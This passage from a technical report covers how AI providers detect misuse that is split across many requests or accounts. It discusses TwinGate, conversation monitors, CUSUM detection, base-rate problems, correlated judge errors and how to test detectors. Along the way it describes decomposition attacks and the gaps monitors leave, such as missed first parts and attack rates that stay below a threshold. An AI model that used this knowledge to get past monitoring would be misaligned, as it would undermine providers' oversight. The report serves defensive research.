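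Some of those refusals may be due to how Sabolić and colleagues built their version, which reviews a cluster once it has five members, whatever the members' scores. If the reviewer judges the cluster harmful, the system refuses every later request assigned to that cluster. One wrong judgement can block many customers who ask about the same subject. A provider can limit this damage by reviewing each new request separately, as Brown and colleagues do, and by letting cluster judgements expire.

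### TwinGate

Clustering by ordinary embeddings works poorly when the parts of a task look unrelated. Someone planning a wedding might ask about hiring a tent, dividing guests into tables and getting wine out of a white tablecloth. These requests serve one goal, but their embeddings are far apart.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by training an encoder, the kind of model that produces embeddings, to place requests for parts of the same harmful goal close together. It uses only the text of each request, because it assumes that requests arrive without a reliable name, network address or session.

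The training method is called asymmetric contrastive learning. Each training batch contains parts of several harmful goals, mixed with benign requests. For each harmful request i, training tries to reduce

loss(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of other requests in the batch that share request i's harmful goal, and the first sum runs over them. The second sum runs over every request in the batch except i. Each z is an embedding, and the setting τ controls how sharply training separates near and distant requests.

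Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains request i, another request that is part of the same goal, and one benign request. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to request i, the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the similarity of the matching request to 0.9 and lowers that of the benign request to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003.

TwinGate's method is asymmetric because it pulls only harmful requests together. Benign requests push harmful groups away but are not grouped themselves, so they stay spread out by subject. Performance collapsed in a version that also grouped benign requests. The training data also included each complete harmful goal, so that parts of a goal with little in common could move towards the same point. TwinGate did much worse without these complete goals.

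Even with this training, the encoder would wrongly match many harmless requests, especially common ones that different customers repeat. TwinGate therefore has a second encoder that the researchers left frozen, meaning they did not train it further. It still measures ordinary similarity in meaning. When a request arrives, TwinGate checks it in two stages:

1. If the frozen encoder finds an earlier request with almost the same meaning, TwinGate repeats its decision on that request.
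2. If it finds none, TwinGate checks the trained encoder's embedding against all stored requests. It refuses the new request if any earlier one is similar enough, and otherwise allows it.

TwinGate then stores both embeddings and the decision. Reusing earlier decisions keeps the system consistent, but it can also repeat a wrong refusal for every customer who later asks the same question. A provider needs a way to correct stored decisions after an appeal.

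The researchers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It includes about 604,000 independent benign requests, along with 250,000 benign goals and 8,681 harmful goals that were divided into parts. They used the same three models to divide both kinds of goal, so that TwinGate could not simply learn to recognise one model's writing style. They kept all parts of a goal together in the training, validation or test data, and the test data never contained the complete harmful goals.

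In testing, TwinGate refused at least one part of more than 76 percent of harmful goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2 percent. It cannot catch a goal's first part because it has nothing earlier to match. In a smaller test, the first refusal came on average at request 2.65, so the actor had already received one or two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one lowered recall from 77 to 73 percent and delayed the average first refusal to request 3.40. Requiring three lowered recall to 51 percent.

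TwinGate's false positive rate is per request and that of Brown and colleagues' monitor is per conversation, so TwinGate's much lower figure doesn't mean it flags fewer benign conversations. If a benign conversation has ten requests, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of refusal, about 2 percent of such conversations will have at least one refusal, slightly more than Brown and colleagues' 1.47 percent. The two teams' data differ too much to show which monitor is better.

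TwinGate's test was also small compared with real traffic. It used a tenth of the dataset, roughly 360,000 requests, which the invented provider receives in about five minutes. Every additional stored request is another chance for an accidental match, so the false positive rate could rise with a longer history. The test also had about one harmful goal for every 29 benign ones, a far higher share than there would be in practice.

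TwinGate cut the success rate of an automated attack from 99 percent without a defence to about 9 percent. The rate was at most 18 percent after the researchers adapted the attack using full knowledge of the system. TwinGate did only slightly worse on goals split up by a model it had not encountered in training.

TwinGate is fast. On a server with four graphics processors (GPUs), it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99 percent of them took less than 300 milliseconds. The invented provider averages about 1,200 requests a second, so one such server could keep up outside peak hours.

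Memory is a bigger problem. Each encoder needs its own store, and a 40 GB GPU held about 6 million requests before performance dropped sharply. Storing one day of the invented provider's traffic would take 34 such GPUs, 17 for each encoder. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar old requests let TwinGate keep only a quarter as many entries with little loss in accuracy, which would reduce the total to about ten GPUs. Even then, storing a month of traffic would take around 300.

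### Monitors that follow one conversation

An older kind of stateful monitor follows a single conversation. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the requests made so far and asked it whether together they served a harmful goal. Such a monitor doesn't need clusters or search, because the requests are already grouped by conversation.

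Giving a monitor the full conversation helps it detect misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful agent conversations and 583 benign counterparts, allowing false alarms on up to 10 percent of the benign ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of the harmful conversations, while one that judged the same message with the full conversation caught 94 percent. Two of Yueh-Han and colleagues' prompts reached about 94 and 95 percent.

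But the alarms often came too early. Pramod and colleagues marked the part of each conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. With those two prompts, the first alarm fell within that part in at most 14 and 26 percent of harmful conversations, respectively. Most other alarms came during preparation, when a provider would have had little evidence to justify a refusal. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TurnGate, a newer monitor that looks for the earliest answer that would give the user enough to carry out the harmful goal.

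Monitors of this kind often miss tasks spread over several conversations. In Brown and colleagues' tests, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every task split up within one conversation but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts. In the ScopeCreep case, each account held one conversation about one small change, so such a monitor would have had almost no history to read.

Mixing all accounts' requests into one history does not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues ran Yueh-Han and colleagues' method over a moving window of requests from the whole stream, and it flagged more than 10 percent of benign requests, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall. Most requests in such a window presumably had unrelated goals, which the method was not designed to handle.

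A single-conversation monitor can be more useful if the provider gives it the combined requests of accounts already linked to each other. Campaign B's 5,000 daily requests would be too many to read in full, but the monitor could read the most suspicious few from each account in time order. But if the provider has wrongly linked two customers' accounts, their unrelated requests may look like parts of one plan.

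### Choosing counts, clusters or retrieval

Retrieval searches stored requests for those most similar to a new request, as TwinGate does. Clusters summarise the stored requests, and simple counts record only how often a pattern appears.

| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counts | The same template from many accounts | Reworded requests | A small amount of memory |
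| Clusters | Reworded requests about one subject | Parts of a task that look unrelated | An embedding for every request and some reviews |
| Retrieval | A few related requests in a large history | Links that its encoder does not recognise | Memory and search time for every stored request |

Simple counts are the best place to start because they take little compute and are easy to check. If the provider also counts cluster labels, it can find broad, repetitive campaigns without calling a language model for each cluster.

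Clusters are worth adding when actors reword their requests but stay on one subject. They also give an investigator a group of conversations to read, which is more useful than a high count alone. However, clustering can split a campaign. If campaign B's task has ten parts and each falls into a different cluster, each cluster receives 500 of the campaign's requests a day. Someone reviewing only one cluster might notice the repetition but miss the overall goal.

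Retrieval makes sense when only a few earlier requests matter and a cluster summary could hide them. An investigator who has confirmed one harmful request can search the logs for similar ones, and the search can be slow because no customer is waiting. Running retrieval live on all traffic is harder to justify. Retrieval also needs a specially trained encoder if the parts of a task look unrelated. TwinGate's training used roughly 7,000 harmful goals, which a provider would have to collect or generate.

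None of these methods can establish from similar meaning alone that one actor sent the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that adapted versions of both monitors blocked almost nothing under strict limits on refusing honest customers.

A provider could reserve live retrieval for subjects where a few answers can do serious damage, such as biological weapons. If those subjects made up 1 percent of the invented provider's traffic, it would need to store 1 million requests a day. Two GPUs of the kind used in TwinGate's tests, one for each encoder, could hold about six days of history. The provider would have to select requests by subject instead of by harm score, because the parts retrieval is meant to connect may all score low.

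## Combining weak scores and setting the alarm threshold

A risk score, a repeated template or a suspicious cluster is usually too unreliable to act on alone. A provider can combine several of these signals into stronger evidence, but then has to decide how strong that evidence must be before it raises an alarm.

### Adding up evidence

Likelihood ratios can help judge whether a job is misuse, just as they help link two accounts. Here the ratio is the rate of a result in misuse divided by its rate in ordinary use. The auditing agent flagged 56.2 percent of adversarial jobs and 1 percent of benign ones, so a flag has a ratio of 56.2. A pass has a ratio of 0.438/0.99, or about 0.44, which is mild evidence that the job is benign.

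Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after the evidence) = ln(starting odds) + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …

Each ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. In campaign A's month, 40 of the 10,000 jobs are bad, so the starting odds are 1 to 249, or log odds of −5.5. A flag adds 4.0 and a pass subtracts 0.8. One flag brings the log odds to −1.5, a probability of 18 percent. A flag from a second, equally accurate and independent check raises them to 2.5, or 93 percent. A signal that is twice as common in bad jobs as in others adds 0.7, so it takes eight of those to reach even odds.

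According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result cited in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), no test with the same false positive rate misses fewer real cases than one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. But to calculate this ratio, the provider must know how often each result occurs in misuse, and it may have only a few confirmed cases to learn from.

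### Detecting a small lasting shift

A simple running total works badly on a live stream. Ordinary results have negative log-likelihood ratios on average, so after a quiet year the total would be far below zero and a new campaign would take a long time to bring it back up. The CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum), introduced in 1954, never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ))

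Xₙ is the latest observation, and the method raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W stays near zero until a campaign starts, after which the average ℓ becomes positive and W climbs.

Xie and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. Nobody could see so small a change by looking at the data. With b at 2, CUSUM detected it after another 60 observations. With b at 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. (The 60 was a lucky run, since the average delay at that threshold would be about 200.)

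When the threshold b is high, the average delay is roughly b/D, where D is the average ℓ after the change. If the observations are independent and the provider knows their distributions before and after the change, a slight modification of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false alarm rate.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single conversation with a language model. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the result to the running sum. If the sum is high but below the alarm threshold, the system runs a further check. A provider could apply the same method to requests from a group of linked accounts.

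Yao Xie, in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), recommends this kind of monitoring for language models in general, but warns that interactions with a model are not independent, because users adapt to earlier answers. A model update can also shift the scores, and the provider then has to measure the normal level again.

### A detector for distributed password guessing

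The closest model for detecting a campaign this way comes from computer security. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for attackers who guess passwords from many computers, each of which makes only a few attempts. Each computer looks much like an honest user who mistypes a password, so Javed and Paxson first looked for a change in the whole site's failure rate and only then tried to identify who had caused it.

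"Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing" used login records from 2005 to 2012 covering 2,243 servers and 4,364 users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US. The study removed attackers who were easy to detect individually, then counted the failures in every 100 login attempts. A fixed number of attempts works better than a fixed period, because two failures out of four in a quiet hour are much weaker evidence than 25 out of 50.

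There were normally 7 failures per 100 attempts, and the researchers wanted to detect a rise of 10. The usual rule is to subtract the normal level and half the rise, which gives

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + failures − 12)

During an attack that raises failures to 17, S grows by about 5 with each batch of 100 attempts. The researchers calculated how the alarm threshold affects false alarms and delay. At the site's average of about five batches a day, their results work out as follows:

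| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 1 batch |
| 10 | 29 days | 3 batches |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 batches |
| 30 | 55 years | 7 batches |
| 40 | 1,450 years | 9 batches |

They chose 20, so the detector would flag such an attack within about a day, after about 50 guesses. An attacker who made at most about 45 guesses a day could stay below the level the detector was designed to catch.

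After an alarm, Javed and Paxson's second step was to find the participants. They removed the computer with the most failed logins and checked whether the alarm remained. About three quarters of alarms disappeared, so a single source had caused them. In the rest, they cleared any computer that had previously logged in successfully under the same username or a nearly identical one. They then looked, partly by hand, for groups of computers that had tried the same servers or usernames.

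The detector flagged 99 periods as apparent attacks, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real ones, the attacking computers shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root". The researchers combined the periods into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 computers, and found that only 37 benign computers had been included. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of the break-ins.

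Nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed. There was also no independent record of which computers were malicious, so the researchers mostly assumed that a computer that never logged in successfully was an attacker. Some of the 9,306 may therefore have been honest users who never managed to log in.

The calculated false alarm rate was also too low. Javed and Paxson's table gives one false alarm every 3,720 batches, or about two years, which makes about four in total, although their text gives the expected rate as two a year, or 16 in total. When they removed the attacks from the data and ran the detector again, it raised 12 false alarms. One likely reason for the excess over four is that the normal failure rate drifted over the years.

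An AI provider could monitor its flagged fine-tuning jobs in the same way. The invented provider normally has about 100 false flags a month. If campaign A submits all 40 jobs within two days, those days will have about 29 flags instead of the usual 7, which is easy to notice. If it spreads them over the month, the total rises from 100 to 122, which is 2.2 standard deviations above normal if honest jobs are independent, and less if they are not. In the login data, the standard deviation was 4.24 failures per batch, compared with 2.55 if every attempt had been independent. With the same extra variation in fine-tuning jobs, campaign A's 22 extra flags would be only 1.3 standard deviations above normal, which could easily be chance.

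Provider-wide totals are no use for detecting campaign B because its requests are only 0.005 percent of traffic. The provider would need a separate CUSUM for each template, cluster or linked group.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and ignore the base rate, which here is the share of all cases that are misuse. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being sick.

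Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. If a detector catches 70 percent of these and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless entries, about 58 percent of its alarms are right. Catching all 20 would raise this only to about 66 percent. A tenfold increase in the false positive rate would lower it from 58 to about 12 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore matters much more than catching the last few intrusions.

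Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

In campaign A's month, the auditing agent would raise about 22 true alarms (40 × 0.562) and 100 false ones (9,960 × 0.01), so about 18 percent of its alarms would be correct. This share depends heavily on the number of bad jobs, which a real provider does not know. With four bad jobs instead of 40, it would be only about 2 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct with 40 bad jobs, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.23 percent with no loss of recall.

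### When errors coincide

Linking can help a great deal. Suppose the provider has correctly sorted all 10,000 jobs into groups of five, each from one actor. Campaign A then accounts for 8 groups and honest customers for the other 1,992. The provider raises an alarm only if a group has at least two flagged jobs.

If errors are independent, the chance of an alarm is one minus the chance of no flags or exactly one:

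- bad group: 1 − 0.438⁵ − 5 × 0.562 × 0.438⁴ ≈ 88 percent
- good group: 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1 percent

On average, the provider gets 7 true alarms and 2 false ones, so 78 percent of alarms are correct. This makes the detector far more useful, even though it judges individual jobs no more accurately than before.

If errors within a group coincide completely, the detector flags either all five jobs or none. The other four jobs then add no information to the first, so the chance of an alarm is again 56.2 percent for a bad group and 1 percent for a good one. The provider gets about 4.5 true alarms and 20 false ones, and the share of alarms that are correct returns to 18 percent.

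Results from real detectors will fall somewhere between independent and identical. The table assumes that all five results are identical in some share of groups and independent in the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two results, which is 0 if they are always independent and 1 if they are always identical.

| Correlation | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
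| 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 0.39 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 40% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the false alarms. Some correlation is likely because one customer's jobs tend to contain the same type of data. For example, the auditing agent tested by Egler and colleagues repeatedly gave the harmless Kashmiri model high scores, so a customer who trains five models on Kashmiri text could easily get five flags for the same mistaken reason. Missed attacks can be correlated too. When the agent could only read training examples, it found some types of attack much harder to recognise than others, so an actor who used one of the harder types in every job might get no flags.

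Asking several different models to judge each job helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers' families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

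For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although chance would produce fewer than one such item. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The correlation could be higher or lower for auditing training files, which is a different task from judging sentences.

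*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and that they particularly overrate weaker models from their own developer. A provider that uses its own model to audit fine-tuned versions of that model should probably add a judge from another developer.

It is better to combine checks that work in different ways, such as an audit of the training data and a measurement of the model's hidden states. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms if they wrongly flag different cases, while accepting an alarm from either one catches more if they miss different cases. In its experiment, a monitor of a model's internal features had some false positives, but none remained when a hand-written sentence parser also had to agree. This is weak evidence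 for combining monitors, because the parser had no false positives even on its own.

The provider can measure the correlation between flags directly. If honest customers with five jobs get two or more flags in 1 percent of cases, instead of the 0.1 percent expected if flags were independent, it should use the 1 percent figure. It can also ask reviewers to record the reason for each flag, and count flags with the same cause as one piece of evidence.

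### Setting the threshold

A provider can base its alarm threshold on the number of cases its reviewers can handle. Suppose each review takes two hours and the invented provider has two reviewers, each with 150 hours a month. They can handle 150 cases a month, so the 122 alarms at a 1 percent false positive rate are manageable. At a 5 percent rate, the auditing agent's recall was 60.1 percent, which would give the provider 24 true alarms and 498 false ones. It would need seven reviewers instead of two and would catch one or two more bad jobs.

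*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes how a security team set such limits for a detector of attackers who search a company's directory of users and computers. The team wanted at least 30 percent recall and no more than one false positive per customer per day. The lowest of three thresholds reached 65 percent recall, and the highest produced 0.17 false positives per customer per day. The team measured recall against approximate labels, so the true figure may differ. A recall target of 30 percent can be acceptable because a detector usually has more than one chance to catch a campaign.

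Pramod and colleagues also treat reviewers' time as fixed and look for the highest recall possible within that limit. They avoid the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, because it depends on how common misuse is in the test data. Their limit of 10 percent false positives suits a comparison of monitors, but it would give the invented provider almost 1,000 false alarms a month from fine-tuning alone.

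Reviewers' capacity sets an upper limit on alarms, but does not tell the provider whether hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile. For that, it has to compare the costs of both kinds of error. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combine a detector's error rates with these costs to find the setting with the lowest expected cost. A simple version is

expected cost = missed cases × M + false alarms × F

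where M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Moving from a 1 to a 5 percent false positive rate catches about 1.6 more bad jobs and adds about 398 false alarms. It is worth doing only if a miss costs more than about 255 times as much as a false alarm.

That could be true if a false alarm takes two hours of a reviewer's time and the job might produce a model that helps with biological weapons. But the provider should estimate M for the whole campaign, because stopping 39 of 40 jobs may prevent little harm unless it leads the provider to the last one.

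The cost of a false alarm depends on what the provider does next, so it needs a different threshold for each response. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of misuse is above

F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the provider should review any job with a probability above 2 percent, so a single flag, which puts the probability at 18 percent, is enough. A ban requires stronger evidence because it can shut down an honest company's product. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty account open during an investigation, the provider should be at least 90 percent sure before banning.

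If the two checks were independent, a customer flagged by both would have a 93 percent probability of being guilty, just enough for a ban. But if the checks' results have a correlation of 0.39, the probability is only about 29 percent. A provider that wrongly assumed independence would then ban more than two honest customers for every guilty one.

A provider can wait for more evidence between reviewing and banning. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is wasteful when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable for a slow campaign that could do only limited harm, but not when the next answer could complete a dangerous task.

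### Testing many groups at once

A threshold that works for one group can fail when the provider tests thousands. With independent errors, only 0.1 percent of the 1,992 honest groups of five raised an alarm, but that still produced two false alarms. A provider unsure how to link the jobs might try ten groupings, based on payment, timing, network address and so on. If only one grouping brings campaign A together and each grouping produces different false alarms, the provider gets 7 true alarms and about 20 false ones, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 78 to 26 percent.

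Analysts can cause the same problem without running a formal test. The month's 122 flagged jobs form 7,381 pairs. If 1 percent of unrelated pairs share a detail, such as the week their accounts signed up, the analyst will find about 74 apparent connections. The provider should therefore decide what counts as a link before looking at which jobs have flags.

For live monitoring, a provider can set a limit on false alarms across all its detectors and divide that limit equally among them. If it runs a CUSUM on each of 100,000 clusters and allows one false alarm a day across all of them, each cluster may have only one every 100,000 days. Meeting that limit requires a higher threshold, but raising the threshold reduces false alarms much faster than it delays detection. In Javed and Paxson's table, each increase of 10 beyond a threshold of 10 makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and adds only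 two batches to the delay. By the approximate formula for delay, detection in each of the 100,000 clusters would take about twice as long as with a single detector allowed one false alarm a year.

Such calculations are least reliable for very rare false alarms, because small departures from the assumed distribution matter most there. Javed and Paxson's detector, set to raise one false alarm every two years, raised about three times as many as their table implied. A provider would do better to run its detectors on past traffic it believes is honest, and raise the threshold until its reviewers can handle the number of alarms.

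## Testing a detector before relying on it

A provider can learn from past traffic how many alarms a threshold will produce, but not how many campaigns the detector misses, because nobody knows which campaigns the traffic contains. To measure misses, the provider has to plant its own campaigns and see which ones the detector catches. Researchers have tested other security software this way since the 1990s, and their mistakes are well documented.

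### Units and measures

An error rate is meaningful only if its denominator is stated. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, which look for attackers on computer networks, for the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA wanted a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique from 2000, McHugh replied that DARPA still had to specify "0.1% of what". At the invented provider, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100,000 false alarms a day if measured over requests, but 10 a month if measured over fine-tuning jobs.

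McHugh argues that the right unit is whatever body of information the system uses to reach a decision. For a filter that judges requests one at a time, that is the request. For a system that judges linked accounts, it is the group. This works for studying one detector, but a provider that wants to compare several needs measures that apply to all of them:

- Campaign recall is the share of campaigns in which the detector raises at least one correct alarm. Campaign B counts once, although it sends 5,000 requests a day.
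- False positives per customer is the share of honest customers who trigger an alarm in a month. A company with 300 linked accounts counts as one customer.
- Time to detection runs from the campaign's first harmful request or job to the first correct alarm.
- Harm done before detection is how much the actor has already received. For campaign B, it is the share of the task's parts that the model has answered. For campaign A, it is whether any job has produced a model that no longer refuses.

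A detector can raise an alarm quickly and still be too late to prevent much. If campaign A's second job produces a working model, an alarm at the third job may come within days of the campaign's start, but the actor already has the model. Averaging detection time over only the caught campaigns also makes a detector that misses slow campaigns look better than it is. One remedy is to report the share of all campaigns that the detector stopped before the actor had everything they needed, so that a missed campaign counts as a failure. In their study of accounts that cannot be linked, Sun and colleagues similarly count an attack as successful once the attacker has received every necessary part.

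The provider also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 variants of harmful conversations in which the agent eventually refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors designed to judge its actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations for most of the models tested. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for campaigns might want those alarms, since a refused attempt is evidence about the person who made it. Either rule is reasonable if the provider chooses it before seeing the results.

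McHugh also objected to Lincoln's reporting of false alarms per day, because that number depends on how busy the network is. On four days that McHugh checked, traffic on Lincoln's network averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, compared with about 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations. The same detector could raise ten times as many alarms a day in that building. A provider that reports alarms per day should also report the volume of traffic.

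### Building the traffic

Lincoln generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks artificially, because real network data is private and records of real intrusions are sensitive. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes both as realistic. McHugh found no published evidence that the artificial traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, but Lincoln apparently had not included it. Since every false alarm comes from the ordinary traffic, McHugh concluded that the false alarm results deserved little weight.

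An AI provider would repeat this mistake if it asked a language model to write its benign test requests. Real customers paste in half a log file, change language in mid-sentence or send the same broken request thousands of times because of a bug. Stored customer traffic is a better source of test requests where privacy rules allow its use. If the provider has to generate some requests, it should compare the detector's results on real and artificial samples. If a detector flags 0.4 percent of real benign requests but only 0.1 percent of artificial ones, a test using only artificial requests will understate its false-positive rate by a factor of four.

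Real traffic may contain real campaigns, so reviewers need to investigate each alarm before calling it false. Leaving out the cases they cannot settle would make the test too easy, because detectors often get those cases wrong.

Planted attacks can be unrealistic too. Lincoln inserted about 300 attacks over ten weeks, split roughly evenly among four categories, although simple probing was by far the most common kind in practice. An overall detection rate from that mix is a poor guide to the rate on any real network. Most of the attacks also targeted a handful of machines, so a participant could have improved its score by watching only those, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so. A test of an API detector would have a similar flaw if every planted campaign ran from accounts that staff opened in the same week, because the detector could find them by account age alone.

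In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) measured how much such accidental clues can matter. They trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play instead. Recall fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent for one detector and from 88.3 to 73.4 percent for the other. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. The first detector's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, so anyone who checked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

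If one language model writes all the planted requests and real customers write the rest, a detector can learn the model's style in the same way. Sun and colleagues avoid this by collecting several requests for each part of a task and repeatedly changing which one belongs to the attacker, while the others stay in the traffic as ordinary customers' requests. The text is the same in every run, so recognising a style does not help the detector.

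Arp and colleagues looked for ten common errors in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90 percent of the papers at least partly. The 2026 review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* still recommends reading the list of errors before designing an experiment.

Some problems remain even with realistic data. In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why security teams rarely used anomaly detection despite its good results in research. Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of normal traffic, and the fact that an operator cannot tell from an alarm about unusual activity whether it is malicious. The test period should therefore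 include at least one product launch, which can look as unusual as an attack. The provider should also measure how long reviewers need to reach a decision from the detector's evidence.

### Including matched benign requests

Most of a provider's traffic looks nothing like an attack, so a detector can have a very low overall false positive rate while still blocking many legitimate requests that resemble misuse. Suppose such requests make up 0.1 percent of honest traffic. A detector that blocks half of them and 0.1 percent of everything else has an overall false positive rate of only 0.15 percent, but it makes the service useless to many security researchers.

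The test therefore needs a separate sample of matched benign requests and a separate limit on how many of them the monitor may block. Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to block at most 1 percent of matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. They collected 11,393 matched requests for 91 harmful programming tasks. A request qualified only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's request. This ensures that the two requests require the same ability rather than merely sharing a subject.

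Few subjects allow such exact checks. For biology or fraud, specialists would have to judge whether two requests give the user the same help. For fine-tuning, the matched cases are customers with a legitimate need for alarming data, such as a company training a classifier to recognise violence.

### Freezing thresholds and testing on new kinds of misuse

If a provider adjusts its detector's threshold after seeing the test results, those results no longer measure how the detector will perform on new traffic. When Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds on the test data, the best of their main monitors raised its first alarm at the right time in about 50 percent of harmful decomposed conversations. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered such scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

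The usual precaution is to use separate data for building the detector, setting its thresholds and testing it. This fails if near-copies of a request end up in more than one part. If a planted campaign sends 5,000 variations of one template and the provider splits the requests at random, nearly every test request will closely resemble one used to build the detector. The provider should group near-duplicates before splitting the data, for example with MinHash, and keep each campaign and each family of related tasks in one part. It should also test the detector on later traffic than it used to build it, because a detector in real use never has future data.

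Sun and colleagues split 82 families of tasks into 30 for training the defences, 20 for the simulated attacker to learn from, 12 for setting thresholds and 20 for the final test. If a monitor exceeded its limit on blocked requests in the final test, they reported the failure and did not change the threshold. They then tested the monitors on 11 families outside the original set.

Holding out whole kinds of misuse matters because detectors often catch only the kinds used to develop them. In both DARPA evaluations, the research systems were very poor at detecting new attacks. McHugh thought the most useful part of the 1999 evaluation was a follow-up in which developers had to explain each miss and false alarm. Many misses had simple causes, such as a type of traffic the developers had chosen not to cover. An AI provider can likewise seek an explanation for every planted campaign its detector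 misses, provided it uses new campaigns for the next test.

### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Most tests of misuse measure either what an attacker can obtain or what a defender can detect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure both with a set of tests called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). Their attacker has a weak model that never refuses and access to a strong model that does. The help gained from the strong model, called misuse uplift, is

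Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

The tasks have to be too hard for the weak model, or the attacker gains nothing by using the strong one. The strong model also has to refuse them when asked directly, or the attacker has no reason to hide. Existing tests often don't meet the second requirement. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge.

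The researchers had GPT-4.1 turn WMDP questions into 4,800 candidate questions that were more dangerous than the originals. They kept the 4,042 for which several strong models agreed on the answer, and then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained models refused. Removing questions that weak models could answer left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

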